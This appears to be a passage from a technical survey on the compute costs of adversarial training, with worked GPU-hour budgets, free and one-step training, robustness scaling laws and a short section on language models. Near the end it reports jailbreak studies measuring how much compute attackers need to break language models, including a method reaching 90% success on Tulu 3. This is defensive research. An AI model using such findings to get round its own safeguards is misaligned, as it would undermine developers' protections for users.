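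| Experiment | Attack steps | K + 1 | Without weight gradients | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues, wider network | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

Software that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them does the full K + 1 times the work of ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues' ratios are below even the lower count, perhaps because an ordinary run also spends time on work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as loading images. For a ten-step attack, 11 times ordinary training is a cautious planning figure, and six to nine times is more typical.

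### A worked budget

Suppose an ordinary training run takes 10 GPU-hours (one GPU working for ten hours). The table uses the cautious count, and its last column is for an owner who tries twenty combinations of settings.

| Training | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for twenty settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 200 |
| One ten-step attack | 110 | 2,200 |
| Worst of three ten-step attacks | 310 | 6,200 |
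| Fine-tuning on one attack, a tenth of the passes | 11 | 220 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst of three, a tenth of the passes | 31 | 620 |

These figures apply when the trainer attacks every image, all three attacks take ten steps, and an attack step takes as much compute as an ordinary update. Except in the fine-tuning rows, they also apply only when the number of passes through the data is the same as in ordinary training. They exclude testing. They also exclude the forward passes that compare the three finished attacks, which would add about 10 GPU-hours to the 310. If the software skips the unneeded gradients, the 110 GPU-hours fall to about 77 and the 310 to about 210.

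A search of twenty settings is small compared with that of Mendes and colleagues, who had 320 combinations to consider when the ordinary and adversarial phases shared their settings, and 2,560 when each phase could have its own. Their 50,000 GPU-hours average only 2.6 per configuration, because no run lasted more than 16 passes through the data.

Fine-tuning needs about a tenth of this compute, but the saving only counts if the short run makes the model as robust as the long one would. The evidence that it does is strongest for models that already resist some attack. After three passes of fine-tuning, Croce and Hein's robust networks came close to the union accuracy of training from scratch. Fine-tuning may work less well for models with no adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues trained networks on clean images and then switched to attacked ones. Networks that switched after the learning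 rate had dropped ended up less accurate on both kinds of image, apparently because they could no longer adapt enough. An owner can raise the learning rate again, but then risks losing more of what the model already does well.

### Free training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid most of the extra cost by using each backward pass twice. "Free" adversarial training works as follows.

1. Run a forward and a backward pass on a batch of altered images, computing the gradients for both the weights and the images.
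2. Use the first set of gradients to update the weights and the second to strengthen the attack.
3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then move to the next batch, starting from the alterations left over from the last one.
4. Make m times fewer passes through the data, so that the total number of updates stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes, free training with m = 8 took 785 and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. Under a twenty-step attack, the free-trained network classified 46.8% of images correctly, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network, but it was 1.3 points less accurate than the PGD-trained network on clean images.

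The trade-off between training time and accuracy was clearer on ImageNet. Free training took 3,016 minutes, compared with 10,435 for two-step PGD training, but accuracy was 4.5 points lower under attack and 3.9 points lower on clean images. Using a much deeper network made up nearly all of the lost accuracy, but training took about 2.4 times as long, which used up most of the time saved.

Gupta and colleagues point out that an owner may need several runs to find a good value of m, because a poor one greatly reduces clean accuracy. Free training was still in use in 2025, when Awad and colleagues trained their robust classifiers with it.

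### One-step attacks and shorter schedules

Wong and colleagues returned to the one-step attack, but added PGD's random start and projection and made the step slightly longer than ε. Each pass through the data takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes. The next table compares three methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same techniques for fast training. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Minutes |
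|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD training | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| One-step training | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |

One-step training took less than a fifth as long as PGD training but lost 4.6 points of robustness. It is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, which reduced robust accuracy to zero when the step size was 16/255.

The fast-training techniques affect training time more than the choice of attack does. They are a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few passes through the data, and lower-precision arithmetic. With them, seven-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. The original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware to reach about the same level, though some of that difference comes from its larger network. With the same techniques, free training took 17.4 minutes to reach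 45%, so it was no longer meaningfully faster than PGD training, and one-step training took 6.3 minutes.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours and free training took 52 hours. Both reached 43% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 60.9% with one-step training and 64.4% with free training. Part of the time saving came from using smaller images early in training.

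### Starting with weak attacks or none

Gupta and colleagues found that the final network classifies attacked images generated early in training almost as accurately as clean ones. They therefore start training on clean images and switch to ten-step attacks once the training loss levels off. This cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5, with comparable or better accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

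The compute saved depends on the switching point. If ordinary training uses 1 unit of compute per pass and ten-step training uses 11, switching halfway gives an average of 6, which is 45% less than using ten-step training throughout. Raising the number of attack steps steadily from zero to ten would save about as much. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that increased the steps this way, but to improve accuracy rather than to save compute.

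For large images, researchers often use fewer steps throughout. *Generalist++* cuts the attack from ten steps to three on ImageNet, and Luo and colleagues use two. The multiplier falls from 11 to 4 with three steps or 3 with two, but the networks never train on the stronger attacks that longer searches find. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues use ten steps and report that TRADES takes 0.161 GPU-hours per pass with a wide network on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. A full run of 100 passes takes about 16 hours, compared with about 17.6 for their own method.

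### How much robustness more compute buys

Owners with large budgets could try to buy robustness with bigger networks and longer training. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks to measure the return. They took the best network at each level of compute and fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

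where accuracy is under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. With such a small exponent, ten times the compute raises accuracy by a factor of only 1.02, for example from 60% to 61.4%. The electricity bill rises almost ninefold.

That curve describes the training recipes of the time, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed that better recipes could do more with the same compute. They fitted a law that separates the size of the network, N, from the number of training images, D:

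$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Higher-quality generated images reduce E. The law implied that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, beat it by about one point.

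Their best network, which sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that training Llama 7B, a small language model, took about 4 × 10²², roughly 40 times as many.

Further scaling would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, about the level they estimate for people, because some attacks within the budget really do make a picture look like something else. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. That extrapolates about a billionfold beyond their largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it is hard to see how any error in the curve could make the current approach practical, and the result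 would be resistance to only one type of attack.

### Language models

The multiplier matters less for a language model if adversarial training happens only during fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning takes 0.1% of the compute used in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. If adversarial training makes fine-tuning use nine times as much compute, that is still less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

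Published compute measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly for small models or classifiers. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study classifiers trained on attacks against their hidden states. An eight-step attack takes about two thirds of the training compute. They reduce compute per update by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness, by building the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed and training only a tiny set of added parameters. The saving is small compared with what free and one-step training achieved for images, but attacks on hidden states already take relatively little compute.

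*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning of a 20-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The longest run had 9,000 updates with 24 images each, on one machine with four H100 GPUs. The attack used only two steps to keep training short.

Larger models need more compute to defend, but perhaps a smaller share of their total. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as

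$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times given the uncertainty in the exponent. If the pretraining budget grows in proportion to N, the defence's share of it falls by about 60%. The training recipe varied with model size, however, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

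### One-off and recurring costs

The owner has to do some of the work only once: writing the attack and training code, training a first robust model and searching for good settings, though a new type of attack may require another search. For each new attack, someone has to find or reproduce it, retrain the model, and test the result against the new attack and all the old ones.

If the owner keeps every known attack in training, each round also takes more compute than the last. If four ten-step attacks arrive one at a time, retraining the same 10 GPU-hour model from scratch on the worst known attack takes 110, 210, 310 and 410 GPU-hours, or 1,040 in total. Fine-tuning for a tenth of the passes takes 104 in total. Fine-tuning with one attack per batch takes 44, since the compute per round doesn't depend on the number of known attacks. The total for worst-case training grows with roughly the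 square of the number of attacks, so it rises relative to the total for training on one attack per batch. Dai and colleagues' measured update times show the same pattern on a smaller scale, and in games, training against a population of opponents multiplies the compute in a similar way.

Retesting can take almost as much compute as a short repair. For example, running four attacks of 100 steps each on 10,000 test images takes 4 million attack steps, while an ordinary training run of 100 passes over 50,000 images processes 5 million images. If each attack step takes as much compute as processing one training image, the test takes 8 GPU-hours, compared with 11 for fine-tuning on one attack. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both used a 40-step PGD attack for routine checks and kept AutoAttack, which needs more compute, for final results. Bartoldson and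 colleagues note that the weaker PGD test overstates accuracy by about one point.

When a new round only adjusts existing test material, retraining takes most of the compute time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives timings for a method that audits a defence by planting special examples in its training data. Refining those examples took 69 seconds, and retraining the model with TRADES took 2 hours and 19 minutes. Finding a new type of attack, however, may take months of skilled work, which GPU-hours do not measure.

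### The attacker's bill

An attacker who wants one image misclassified needs far less compute than the defender. A 1,000-step attack takes 1,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Ten-step adversarial training takes 11 pairs per image, or 55 million pairs for the 5 million images processed, which is enough for 55,000 such attacks. In the worked budget, the defender uses 110 GPU-hours and the attacker uses about seven seconds.

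The comparison is less lopsided when there are many attackers or many images, because the defender spends compute once per repair, while attackers spend it on every image. The defender loses this advantage when a single attack works on many inputs. The adversaries that beat KataGo could win game after game once trained, and training the latest took under 1% of the compute used to train its victim.

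Robustness can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks take enough extra compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, such as 50%, against language models. Two models may both fail eventually, but one may take many times as much compute to break. Further training can also reduce the compute that an existing attack needs. In tests on the open model Tulu 3, a jailbreak method called JailBroken needed less compute after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, than after the earlier stages, and its success rate rose to 90%. Developers who adversarially retrain a model may therefore have to retest its robustness after each later round of ordinary training.

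Extra compute may also help attackers more than defenders. According to Canale's survey of earlier results, larger models learn more from each adversarial training example, but attacks improve faster than adversarial training as both scale up.
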